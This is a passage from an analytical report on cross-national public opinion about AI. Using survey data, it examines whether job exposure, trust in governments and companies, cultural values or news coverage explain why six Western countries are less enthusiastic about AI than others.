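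Japan also gives reason to doubt that general job insecurity explains nervousness about AI. Fortune (2026) reports a survey by the payroll company ADP in which only 5% of Japanese workers felt their jobs were secure, the lowest share of any market, compared with 38% in Nigeria, the highest. Yet the Japanese were the least nervous public in the 2025 AI Monitor.

### Who expects to gain?

Expectations about the economy divide the countries in much the same way. In the 2026 AI Monitor, 14% of Canadians thought AI would improve their country's economy. In the United States, 24% thought so, and 40% expected AI to make the economy worse. Carmichael (2025), in *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, noted that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those that most expected it to help their economies.

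The Google survey makes it possible to compare several beliefs using the same respondents. These correlations are calculated from the published national figures.

| Belief | Country-level correlation with leaning towards excitement |
|---|---|
| AI is likely to benefit people like me | 0.95 |
| AI will create jobs and help workers | 0.80 |
| AI already lets me do my job faster or more efficiently | 0.69 |
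| I'll have to find a new industry or role | 0.31 |
| Average concern about job losses and heavier workloads | −0.46 |

Leaving out Japan raises the second correlation from 0.80 to 0.93. Expected gains are clearly a better guide to a country's excitement than worry about job losses, which fits the Melbourne results on benefits and risks.

The correlation of 0.95 doesn't establish that people in the six countries are unenthusiastic because they don't expect to gain, since it may be so high partly because the two questions overlap. Asking whether AI will benefit people like you is not very different from asking whether it has more benefits than drawbacks, and someone who dislikes AI for another reason, such as distrust of the companies behind it, will probably say no to both. To that extent, low expectations are part of what needs explaining. The question about whether AI will create or eliminate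 jobs is more specific, so it's somewhat better evidence of a cause, though general feelings about AI could affect that answer too.

In the 2026 AI Monitor, 49% of Americans said AI had saved them time at work, twice as many as expected it to help the economy. Perhaps they don't think small savings of time add up to much, or they expect someone else to collect the profits, especially if they believe the economy is rigged.

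### Are people in exposed jobs more negative?

People in the jobs AI threatens most are, on the whole, more worried about it. *What is Work For?* found that 40% of white-collar workers were concerned about AI replacing them, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Earlier automation mostly threatened routine manual work, so this reversal suggests that workers have a fair idea of what current AI can do.

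Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found the same among users of its chatbot, Claude. It measured an occupation's exposure as the share of its tasks for which people use Claude. For every 10-percentage-point increase in exposure, the share of users who described a threat to their own job rose by 1.3 percentage points. Users in the most exposed quarter mentioned the threat three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. Software engineers, for example, worried more than primary school teachers.

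The respondents had personal Claude accounts and chose to take part. Anthropic asked them directly about little of this and instead used Claude to infer their occupations and fears from what they wrote. The pattern is believable, but the exact numbers aren't a reliable guide to people outside that group.

Gallup International's results seem to point the other way. Less educated people were slightly more likely to be worried than not about losing their jobs to AI (+1), while more educated people were mostly unworried (−14). But that may only reflect differences between countries, since people in poorer countries are more worried and more often have little schooling.

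Workers whose jobs are more exposed to AI worry more, but this doesn't help to explain the gap between countries. People in rich countries are less afraid for their own jobs than people elsewhere, even though more of them do office work, which is more exposed.

Exposure also doesn't always make people negative about AI as a whole. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 73% of recruiters hiring software developers were positive about AI, compared with 70% of those hiring office assistants and 49% of those hiring graphic designers. AI can do a good deal of both coding and design, so exposure alone can't explain the 24-point difference between recruiters in those two fields.

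Whether AI feels like a tool or a rival may matter more. Anthropic found that some artists and writers considered AI too rigid to help with their work but feared it would make work harder to find. If the design recruiters often hear such complaints, that would help explain their pessimism.

### Does benefiting from AI change people's minds?

People who benefit from AI generally like it more. In the same study of recruiters, 73% of those who used AI more than monthly were positive about it, compared with 42% of those who used it less. Countries show a similar pattern. In the 2026 AI Monitor, 90% of people in China said AI had saved them time at work, far more than in the United States or in Germany, where 38% did.

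But people who already like AI are more likely to try it, and to notice when it helps. The recruitment study's experiment tested how AI skills affect applicants' prospects. It didn't assign recruiters to use AI, so it can't show that using AI made them more positive. The same problem affects Stanford HAI's comparison of the American public and AI experts. In a 2024 survey, 73% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. The experts know the technology much better, but they also chose to make it their career.

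Benefiting from AI doesn't necessarily make people feel safe, either. Among Anthropic's respondents, those whose work AI had slowed down were unusually likely to see a threat to their job. Among everyone else, the more AI had sped up their work, the more threatened they felt. If a task that took you two hours now takes fifteen minutes, you might well wonder how long your employer will need you. Early-career users worried more than senior ones and were less likely to say they personally benefited (60% compared with 80%).

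This could partly explain why opinion of AI fell in the United States in 2026 as use of it rose, especially among the young. It also makes the Thai and Indian answers less surprising, since a worker who sees AI doing more of the job has reason both to be impressed and to expect to be replaced.

South Korea suggests that a country can be optimistic about AI without having gained much from it yet. In the Google survey, only 13% of South Koreans said AI already helped them do their job faster or more efficiently, slightly fewer than in the United States (16%) or Canada (15%). But another 37% expected it to do so within five years, the highest share of any country, and only 6% thought it never would. In Germany, a similar share (10%) had already seen such a gain, but 25% thought they never would.

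## Does distrust of governments and companies explain it?

Distrust probably explains some of the pessimism in the United States, but not the pessimism of the six countries as a group. Americans have little faith in their government to regulate AI, while Germans, Canadians, Australians and the Dutch have much more in theirs. In Pew's random samples, these four publics trust their own country on AI more than most other publics do.

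### What Ipsos suggested

Ipsos added a statement to its 2025 AI Monitor about trusting one's own government "to regulate AI responsibly". That June, *'Anglosphere' most nervous about rise of AI, global survey finds* (Booth, 2025) reported in the *Guardian* that people in English-speaking countries were more nervous about AI than people in the largest EU economies. Booth wrote that this difference appeared to correlate with levels of trust in governments to regulate AI.

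Ipsos said low trust could explain some of the nervousness in the United States, but that expectations about the economy were perhaps a more compelling reason for differences in enthusiasm. Ipsos' *The British reserve*, about the 2026 results, still links British nervousness to a "deep-seated trust deficit".

These are the 2025 figures for the six countries and some useful comparisons.

| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI | AI products make me nervous | More benefits than drawbacks |
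|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 64% | 42% |
| Japan | 32% | 29% | 48% |
| Hungary | 33% | 55% | 48% |
| Canada | 40% | 64% | 40% |
| Australia | 46% | 67% | 47% |
| South Korea | 46% | 40% | 67% |
| Netherlands | 48% | 52% | 43% |
| Germany | 49% | 46% | 49% |
| Belgium | 49% | 50% | 41% |
| India | 65% | 65% | 67% |
| Singapore | 81% | 58% | 73% |
| *Average of 30 countries* | *54%* | *53%* | *56%* |

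Across all 30 countries, trust in government and nervousness are almost uncorrelated (about 0.04, calculated from the published figures). Japan is the clearest exception to the theory that distrust explains nervousness, with very low trust and the least nervousness of any country. Without Japan, the correlation is about −0.15, which is still very weak. Trust is 46% in Australia, Sweden and South Korea, but nervousness is 67%, 55% and 40% respectively.

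The theory works better within the West. Across the 15 countries in Europe, North America and Australia, the correlation between trust in government and nervousness about AI is about −0.6. Poles trusted their government most and were the least nervous, while Americans trusted theirs least and were among the most nervous. There are big exceptions even in the West. Irish people, for example, were 18 points more nervous than Germans but trusted their government equally. In the other 15 countries the correlation is positive, at about 0.6, or 0.4 without Japan. Singaporeans and Indians, for example, trusted their governments more than Brazilians and South Koreans did, but were also more nervous. Britain and Germany fit the Western pattern, but it disappears across all 30 countries.

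Trust is much more closely related to whether people see more benefits than drawbacks in AI. The correlation is about 0.78, so differences in trust statistically account for about 60% of the differences between countries on this question. The correlation between trust and excitement is about 0.7. In the Ipsos data, people in more trusting countries expect more good from AI but are no less nervous about it.

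### Random samples change the picture

In the same year, Poushter and colleagues asked Pew's random samples how much they trusted their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively, and got very different results.

| Country | Trust their government (Ipsos) | Trust their country (Pew) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 49% | 70% |
| Netherlands | 48% | 68% |
| Australia | 46% | 65% |
| Canada | 40% | 64% |
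| United States | 31% | 44% |
| India | 65% | 89% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 74% |
| Mexico | 67% | 50% |
| Brazil | 48% | 36% |
| Argentina | 61% | 33% |

All six countries were below average for trust in the Ipsos poll. Of the five that Pew covered, only the United States was below the median of 55%. Among the countries in both polls, the two measures of trust correlate at only about 0.3.

Wording could explain part of the difference. "Germany" includes courts, regulators and civil servants, whereas "the government of Germany" may make people think of the politicians in office. A German who dislikes the chancellor could easily trust Germany but not its government. But wording doesn't explain why Argentina and Mexico moved in the other direction. Online samples might explain that, if the Argentines and Mexicans whom Ipsos reaches are more trusting than the rest of the population.

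The strength of the link between trust and optimism depends heavily on which poll's trust figures are used. In the countries covered by both Ipsos and Pew, Ipsos's trust figures have a correlation of about 0.75 with its benefits question. With Pew's trust figures instead, the correlation falls to about 0.3, and it is slightly negative when India and Indonesia are excluded. The strong link in the Ipsos data may therefore come partly from asking both questions of the same people. If a pollster reaches unusually upbeat people in one country, that country's scores for both trust and benefits will be higher.

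Pew's own data give some support to the *Guardian*'s version. Across the 25 countries, trust in one's own country has a moderate negative correlation (about −0.5) with being more concerned than excited. The relationship is strongest at the extremes, where Greeks are very distrustful and very concerned, and Indians are the reverse.

Australia and Canada don't fit this explanation, because their publics are both trusting and concerned. Among people who were mainly concerned about AI, 62% in the Netherlands, 60% in Canada, 56% in Germany and 55% in Australia trusted their country to regulate it. These shares are higher than among mainly excited people in Greece (51%) or Japan (52%). Trust is high in the Netherlands and Australia even though both countries have had scandals over automated welfare decisions.

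The theory could still hold if people are thinking of American regulators rather than their own. Many of the best-known AI products are American, and only about a third of people in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Australia trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. Answers to the benefits question correlate slightly more closely with trust in the United States (about 0.4) than with trust in one's own country, but 20 countries are too few to show a real difference. Mexico and Turkey also don't fit the theory well, since fewer than a quarter of people in either country trust American regulation, yet both are among the ten most positive countries in the Ipsos poll.

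### Does trust make people optimistic?

Within countries, trust and enthusiasm are correlated. In 19 of the 25 countries, Poushter and colleagues found that people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. The gap was 26 points in Australia, 23 in the Netherlands, 22 in Germany and 19 in Canada.

Trust could produce optimism, since a risky technology is less alarming if someone competent is supervising it. But optimism could also produce trust. Someone who thinks AI is mostly harmless needs little from a regulator, while someone who expects mass unemployment may doubt that any government could handle it.

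Or both could reflect how people feel about their country. Most people probably haven't studied AI policy, and there is good evidence that their trust in AI regulators partly reflects this general feeling. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country on AI. In the United States, where Republicans held the presidency, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners.

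Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), a survey of 2,840 registered voters, found that Republicans saw more upside in AI than other voters did and that Democrats were the most worried about jobs. Trust in the government could be making Republicans more optimistic, but it could equally be that party loyalty shapes both trust and optimism, or that Republicans are friendlier to business. If Democrats became more optimistic about AI and Republicans less so once a Democratic president was in charge of regulating it, trust would look much more like a cause.

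Answers to another Ipsos question also suggest something more general than confidence in regulators. Ipsos asked whether respondents trusted *people* not to discriminate against any group, which has nothing to do with AI. The answers have a correlation of about 0.76 with those to the benefits question, almost as high as for trust in government. Respondents in some countries may simply be more trusting, or more inclined to give pollsters favorable answers. Either tendency would raise the scores for government and for AI without one causing the other.

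### Can distrust make people keener on AI?

*Conditional Values* points out that distrust could also make people more positive about AI. It describes a "stewardship" route, in which people welcome AI because they trust institutions to manage it, and a "substitution" route, in which they welcome it because they distrust the humans it might replace. For example, someone who thinks local officials take bribes may prefer to have a machine decide on permits.

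Latin America looks like a plausible case of substitution. In the 2025 AI Monitor, 61% of Argentines trusted AI not to discriminate, compared with 38% who trusted people not to. The figures were 73% and 53% in Mexico, and 54% and 37% in Brazil. In the six countries, this gap was 1 to 8 points. Pew found low trust in national regulation of AI in Argentina and Brazil, and people in both see more benefit in AI than people in the six countries.

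But Poles had the widest gap of all, at 25 points, and only half of them said AI had more benefits than drawbacks. *Conditional Values* doesn't settle this either, because its World Values Survey data don't show whether people want AI to replace any particular institution. The two routes could also operate in different places, with stewardship in Singapore and substitution in Argentina. That would help explain why trust in government predicts opinion of AI so unreliably across the world.

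Among individuals, trust may not have a very large effect. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) covers 20 economies and includes trust in institutions among the influences on opinion. *Conditional Values* describes most of the individual effects Rice and Wu found as small.

### Is it the companies?

Except in the United States, people in the six countries are more suspicious of companies than of governments. The 2025 AI Monitor asked whether people trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. It also asked whether wider use of AI to enhance product images would make them trust companies and brands more or less.

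| Country | Trust companies with their data | Would trust brands more | Would trust brands less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 41% | 26% | 30% |
| Belgium | 41% | 20% | 36% |
| Netherlands | 39% | 20% | 35% |
| Australia | 33% | 20% | 49% |
| United States | 33% | 22% | 38% |
| Canada | 30% | 17% | 44% |
| *South Korea* | *39%* | *34%* | *20%* |
| *Indonesia* | *72%* | *70%* | *10%* |

In the six countries, an average of 36% of people trusted companies with their data, compared with 60% in the ten countries most positive about AI. Across all 30 countries, this trust correlates with answers to the benefits question at about 0.85, more strongly than trust in government does. Its correlation with nervousness is again close to zero (−0.05).

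Ipsos has asked about trust in companies every year, so changes in it can be compared with changes in views of AI. If trust matters, countries where it falls should become less positive about AI. Between 2023 and 2025, the changes in the two measures had a correlation of about 0.5 across the 29 countries with figures for both years. In Singapore, trust in companies rose by 10 points and the benefits score by 9. In Brazil, they fell by 9 and 6. Comparing changes gives better evidence of a connection than comparing levels, because it ignores lasting differences between countries, such as a habit of giving favorable answers. However, an unusually cheerful sample in one year would still push up both scores.

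The six countries fit this pattern poorly. Their average trust in companies fell from 39% to 36% over those two years, while the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose. In Australia, trust in companies fell 5 points and the share seeing more benefits than drawbacks rose 7 points. Growing trust in companies therefore doesn't explain why these publics became more positive about AI up to 2025.

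South Korea again shows that people can like AI without trusting the companies. Only 39% of South Koreans trusted companies with their data, the same share as in the Netherlands, but they were 24 points more likely than the Dutch to say AI had more benefits than drawbacks.

### Would better rules change people's minds?

In *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), respondents put laws introduced by national authorities among the most important ways to increase trust in AI, along with clear communication by AI providers and education. Americans have a low opinion of the people who would write AI rules, yet Stanford HAI reports that 41% think federal regulation of AI won't go far enough, compared with 27% who think it will go too far.

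The measures people say would reassure them don't necessarily do so. In a review, Biały and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers gave people general information about ethical AI and then asked about government projects that used AI. The information had little effect on people's trust or their support for the projects. Their existing trust in government and in AI, and their worries about privacy, were better predictors. The review also covers a study in Thailand, which found that trust in the government's use of AI depended largely on trust in the government overall. If that holds elsewhere, a new AI law might do little to reassure people who distrust the state that passed it.

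The largest recent experiment on regulation addresses the slightly different question of how people want AI to be regulated. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person chose between pairs of made-up proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, so the researchers could work out how much each feature affected people's choices.

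People chose proposals that put safety first 12 points more often than those that put innovation first. Who was in charge mattered much less, and governments were preferred by about 3 points. The preference for governments came from China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology companies regulate themselves, which fits the idea that some people see AI or its makers as an alternative to the state.

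Americans would rather have the government in charge of AI than the companies, even though most don't trust it to do the job well. In parallel surveys in the United States and China, people in both countries similarly trusted their own government on AI more than any other body they were asked about, and their rival's government least (Li 2026, *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*).

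Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it, but that trust in government made no difference. By contrast, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), based on a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, found that people who trusted the government were more supportive of regulation, while those who trusted AI companies were less so. The American survey covered slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems, and supporting those measures is a much bigger step than agreeing that AI "requires regulation". People may need to trust the government before they support giving it such powers.

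Companies may be able to earn some trust by behaving differently. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho had people read descriptions of AI companies with different practices. Explaining the technology clearly and seeking public feedback raised trust the most, and following outside standards also helped. Technical performance mattered less, apparently because people assumed the products worked well enough for their limited needs.

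None of these experiments tested whether stronger safeguards make people more optimistic about AI overall. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by telling a random half of respondents about a real safeguard, such as an independent audit, and then asking everyone the benefits question. Running the experiment in both Canada and South Korea would be especially informative, because South Koreans are already optimistic without much trust in their government or the companies.

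## Do culture, values or news coverage explain it?

Broad values explain little about which countries like AI. Researchers have found cultural differences in what people want from AI and how much they fear it, but those differences don't match the divide between optimistic and unenthusiastic countries. News coverage could matter more, especially for sudden changes of opinion, but there is little evidence about its effect.

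### Do people's values predict their view of AI?

The largest recent test uses the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey on topics such as religion, politics and family. In *Conditional Values*, Sam Flanders and Melati Nungsari analysed provisional data from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories. Only two of the six countries, Canada and the United States, are in the data.

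About 47% of the survey's respondents said AI is good for humanity and 35% said it is bad, while 12% had never heard of AI. Among those who chose good or bad, 57% chose good.

Flanders and Nungsari trained a statistical model to predict these answers from nearly 300 other items in the survey. Given one person who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, the model rated the first as more favourable about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

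The best predictor was optimism about science and technology, which the survey measured by asking whether they make the world better or worse. In separate models for each country, this question was regularly among the ten best predictors in 20 of the 24. Gender, the next most common, was regularly in the top ten in only five countries, and age and views on immigration in four each. Models trained on 23 countries did worse at predicting answers in the remaining one, at about 65% on average. They did little or no better than guessing in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco.

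This may restate attitudes to AI rather than explain them, because people who think technology makes the world worse will probably think the same of AI. Flanders and Nungsari reply that the questions are distinct, because AI raises particular worries about surveillance, jobs and machines making decisions. Their results partly support them. If the two questions measured the same thing, the answers should be linked in every country, but the researchers found no clear link in the four countries just mentioned.

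Even so, the finding explains only a little. Without the science question, the model still got 75% of pairs right, so most of the information in that question is also in people's other answers. And if optimism about technology does shape opinion of AI, we would still need to know why some publics are less optimistic.

The researchers also sorted respondents into eleven "value profiles" using 243 survey items, none of them about AI, and then compared what each group thought of AI. The least favourable group was religious people with restrictive views on family morality, at 49.1%. The most favourable, at 62.2%, was secular people with liberal views on private life and less confidence in institutions. But three other religious groups were at 60% or 61%, so secular people aren't generally keener on AI than religious ones.

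The profiles account for only 0.7% of the variation in individual opinions, so knowing someone's profile barely helps in guessing what they think of AI. Canadians, for example, are the largest national group in the most favourable profile, but also in another secular, liberal profile where only 54.1% were favourable.

Finally, Flanders and Nungsari grouped the countries by their values, again without using opinions of AI.

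| Group | Countries and territories | Favourable, among people who took a side |
|---|---|---|
| Religious and traditional | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% |
| Secular and liberal | Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0% |
| Mixed | Bolivia, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3% |

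These groupings weaken the case that values explain the gap. Canada and the United States are in the same group as Singapore and Thailand, two of the most positive countries in the Ipsos polls. The secular group as a whole is also slightly more favourable than the mixed group, which includes Nigeria, Malaysia and Peru.

The religious group's lead is overstated because the percentages exclude people who had never heard of AI, who were more common in that group. If those people are counted as not favourable, the secular group comes first at roughly 57%, followed by the religious group at 54% and the mixed group at 50%.

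### Do people in East Asia want a different kind of AI?

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests a more specific theory from cultural psychology. Many Americans of European descent see themselves as separate individuals who act on the world, while many Chinese people see themselves as connected to other people and to their surroundings, which also act on them. If people think of AI in the same way, the first group should want to control it and the second should want to feel connected to it.

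The researchers surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people online. Each person read about one of six imaginary AI systems, such as one that manages a home or one that monitors endangered species. They rated how important it was for people to control that AI and to feel connected to it. They also chose between nine pairs of descriptions of an ideal AI, scoring 1 for the version with less influence over people and 2 for the version with more.

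| Measure | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese | Variation that lies between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Influence an ideal AI should have (1 to 2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

Chinese and European American respondents differed least over control, the best-known part of the theory. Chinese respondents also wanted control, and rated it almost as important as connection. The two groups differed far more in the kind of AI they preferred. About 82% of Chinese respondents chose an AI with feelings and emotions, compared with 24% of European Americans, and 76% chose one with autonomy, compared with 28%.

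The three groups were small and differed in other ways. The Chinese respondents were about nine years younger on average than the European Americans, and 70% of them were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans. The results held when Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, but the researchers acknowledge that other differences could still matter.

More importantly, Ge and colleagues asked what people want from an ideal AI, not whether they think AI does more good than harm. Someone who insists on controlling AI could still be very optimistic about it. Ge and colleagues suggest that the American focus on control may feed distrust of AI companies, but they didn't test this. One test would be to compare groups within the United States. If the theory explains optimism, African Americans, who care more about connection, should be more positive about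 AI than European Americans.

Accounts of Japan often include religion and fiction as well. Ge and colleagues quote the roboticist Kohei Ogawa, who said that in Japan "we can always see a deity inside an object". They also contrast *Sayonara*, a 2015 Japanese film in which a robot reads poems to a dying woman, with American films like *The Terminator*. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026) similarly note in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* that American films often present robots as dangerous, while East Asian stories more often make them helpers or heroes.

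These are plausible reasons for Japan's low nervousness about AI. But familiarity hasn't made the Japanese optimistic. In 2025 they scored about the same as Germans on the benefits question and well below South Koreans. Friendly robots in East Asian films also can't explain why Mexicans, Peruvians and South Africans are so positive.

People in China and the United States may also differ less in how they think about AI than the theory suggests. Zhang and colleagues found that people in both countries trusted AI less than they trusted those close to them, but more than they trusted strangers.

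Outside East Asia, the contrast between individualist and collectivist cultures doesn't explain attitudes to AI any better. Germany is usually considered more individualist than Serbia, yet *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* found that its German sample was more positive than its Serbian one. Each sample had fewer than 120 people, so this is only weak evidence against the theory.

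### Why do Japanese people trust AI more than the British?

A comparison of Japan and the United Kingdom shows how much of a national difference can remain after researchers measure the obvious causes. *Beyond the machine* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) surveyed 2,195 people in Japan and 1,040 in the United Kingdom in November 2024, using an online panel in each country. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in AI was 3.41 in Japan and 2.48 in the United Kingdom, both below the midpoint of 4.

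| Average answer (1 to 7) | Japan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 3.41 | 2.48 |
| Optimism about AI | 4.30 | 3.65 |
| "AI scares me" | 4.48 | 4.88 |
| AI will replace my job | 3.63 | 3.24 |
| I know how AI can help me | 3.79 | 3.53 |
| Trust in government | 3.36 | 2.85 |
| Trust in university scientists | 4.19 | 4.76 |
| Trust in people generally | 3.12 | 3.52 |

In both countries, people trusted AI more if they trusted the government, scientists and other people, and if they were optimistic about AI. They trusted it less if it scared them. The two publics therefore seem to form their opinions in broadly similar ways.

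Pickering and colleagues analysed each country separately, so they didn't calculate how much of the gap these factors explain, but their published figures allow a rough estimate. If British people had the same average answers and background as the Japanese, but the link between each factor and trust stayed as it is in Britain, their trust in AI would rise from 2.48 to about 2.74, closing a little over a quarter of the gap. Giving the Japanese the British averages would lower their trust by only about 0.05 points.

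The estimates are so low mainly because some of the differences cancel out. The Japanese are more optimistic about AI and trust their government more, but they trust scientists and other people less. Optimism about AI is also a questionable explanation because it is so close to trust in AI. Without it, the measured factors would explain even less.

Some of the remaining three-quarters or more could come from how people use the scale rather than from Japanese culture. Japanese answers were less spread out than British ones on all eight of these measures, and their averages were closer to the midpoint on seven. A habit of choosing middling answers would raise Japan's score for trust in AI, because most people in both countries gave low scores.

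The survey also found that Japanese workers who expected AI to replace their job trusted AI slightly more, while in Britain there was no clear link. Pickering and colleagues suggest that this may reflect cultural ideas about adaptation and living in harmony with technology. They also point out that Japan's ageing population and shortage of workers could make automation look necessary. The second explanation is more economic than cultural, and the survey can't show which is right.

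### Fears about AI in 20 countries

A much wider study, *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* by Dong, Conway and colleagues, found no link between fear of AI and standard measures of national culture. The researchers surveyed 500 people in each of the 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany and the United States. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist.

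Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States (above 64) and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China (below 53). These differences were much larger than chance would produce. They also fit the first AI Monitor, in which Indians, Saudis and Americans were similarly nervous, although Indians and Saudis were far more positive about AI.

The researchers then compared fear of AI with GDP, religiosity, how strictly a society enforces its norms, and a well-known set of cultural scores that includes individualism and respect for hierarchy. None had a statistically significant correlation with fear of AI in any of the six jobs. With only 20 countries, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.44 to be significant, so the study could have missed weaker links. Still, the results suggest that no single cultural score predicts fear of AI well.

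Dong and colleagues had more success with a theory about the jobs themselves. They asked people how much each job requires eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and intelligence, and how much of each trait AI could ever have. They expected people to be more afraid when they thought AI had less of a trait than the job required. For example, someone who thinks that a judge must be fair and that AI can't be fair should fear an AI judge more.

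Individual answers supported the theory only weakly. Each additional requirement that AI could meet went with about one point less fear, and the number of requirements met accounted for less than 1% of the variation between people. The theory fitted the averages for each job in each country better, accounting for about 40% of the variation. But much of that came from differences between jobs, because people nearly everywhere fear AI judges more than AI journalists. After adjustment for the job, the theory accounted for about 15%.

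China, Japan and Turkey, the three least fearful countries, didn't fit the theory at all. Dong and colleagues sensibly give this little weight, since a few exceptions among 20 countries are likely by chance. But an explanation for low fear would be most useful for those three countries.

### Is it the news?

Western news coverage of AI was mostly favourable in the years before ChatGPT, which counts against the idea that it made Western publics gloomy. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) analysed articles published between November 2020 and November 2022 in one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most articles presented AI in terms of progress or the economy, and most of the positions they reported were favourable. They gave little attention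 to ethical questions.

Ipsos did the interviews for its first AI Monitor in the middle of that period, so hostile newspaper coverage is unlikely to explain the low German and American scores. However, coverage in China or India could have been even more favourable.

Other studies find a more cautious tone. *Disappointment or hype?* found that three prominent American newspapers tended to focus on everyday uses of AI instead of speculating about the future. Articles were more positive when they quoted only developers or sellers talking about their own products. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. It found their coverage more critical than people who accuse journalists of hyping AI tend to assume.

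Direct comparisons of news coverage between countries are mostly too small to show whether it explains differences in opinion. *Contrasted media frames of AI during the COVID-19 pandemic* found American coverage more optimistic than pessimistic and European coverage more balanced, even though Pew found Americans more concerned about AI than Germans or the Dutch. But it analysed only 35 articles, all about AI and the pandemic. *News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence in Online News* (2026) found CNN more negative than Singapore's CNA, which matches opinion in the two countries, but it covered only 44 stories, all about the use of AI in journalism.

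News coverage of AI can differ in subject as well as tone. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and found that journalists in different countries emphasised different risks. Left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets also differed, so people in the same country may get quite different impressions of AI from the news.

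The media-monitoring company Carma seems to have come closest to linking coverage with national opinion. According to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 and surveyed 6,300 people in 19 markets. It rated 57% of the coverage as positive and found that the media overstated public excitement in most markets. Chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive.

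This suggests that people are often gloomier than the news they get, rather than made gloomy by it. But it doesn't show whether publics are more optimistic where coverage is more positive. Even if they are, editors may be matching their coverage to what readers already believe. A better test would track the tone of coverage month by month alongside repeated polls in the same countries, to see which changes first. It would also need to include social media, since American opinion has worsened most among people under 30, who probably read few newspapers.

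### Is "culture" just a name for what's left over?

People often cite culture when income, jobs and trust fail to explain a difference between countries, but this reasoning can easily become circular. If the only evidence that a country has a culture of technological optimism is that its people like AI, then citing that culture doesn't explain why they like it.

A cultural explanation is more convincing if researchers measure culture separately and then show that it predicts opinion of AI. The studies above did measure it separately, but had limited success in predicting opinion from it. Grouping countries by values puts Canadians with Singaporeans, although their opinions of AI differ, and standard cultural scores don't predict fear of AI. Ge and colleagues found large differences in what people want AI to be like, but that is a different question from how positive they are about it. A narrower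 measure, such as a country's attitude to privacy, might predict opinion better.

National values usually change over decades, so they also don't easily explain why the German benefits score fell by 12 points in a single year. That fall was larger than the 9-point gap between the highest and lowest of the six countries in 2025. Culture is a more natural explanation for Canada, where the score has been low in all five polls.

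A slow-changing culture could still affect how people react to sudden events. After the release of ChatGPT, nervousness rose twice as much in Australia as in Germany, so the same event can affect publics differently. But culture would then explain the size of a reaction, and we would still need an event to explain its timing.

News coverage can change fast enough to explain the fall in German optimism. But none of the content analyses above covers German newspapers after 2022, so we don't know whether their coverage of AI became more negative before public opinion did.

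## Are the six countries unenthusiastic for the same reasons?

The reasons probably differ. Few people in any of the six countries think AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Canadians, Australians and Americans are also nervous about it, while Germans, Belgians and the Dutch are less nervous than people in the average country.

### Worried or unimpressed?

The table compares the first AI Monitor with the latest one.

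| Country | Nervous, 2022 | Nervous, 2026 | More benefits than drawbacks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 49% | 67% | 34% |
| Australia | 51% | 67% | 43% |
| United States | 52% | 64% | 38% |
| *Average of these three* | *51%* | *66%* | *38%* |
| Netherlands | 36% | 47% | 38% |
| Belgium | 42% | 46% | 41% |
| Germany | 37% | 41% | 37% |
| *Average of these three* | *38%* | *45%* | *39%* |

In Ipsos's 2026 poll, the two groups gave almost the same answers about benefits but were 21 points apart on nervousness. Average nervousness across all 32 countries was 50%. New Zealand, Ireland and Great Britain (62%) were also among the most nervous countries, and Ipsos's British office writes of "more anxious anglophone countries".

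People in the three English-speaking countries are worried about AI, while those in the other three seem mostly unimpressed by it. In Germany, for example, 38% of people say AI has saved them time at work, compared with an average of 62%.

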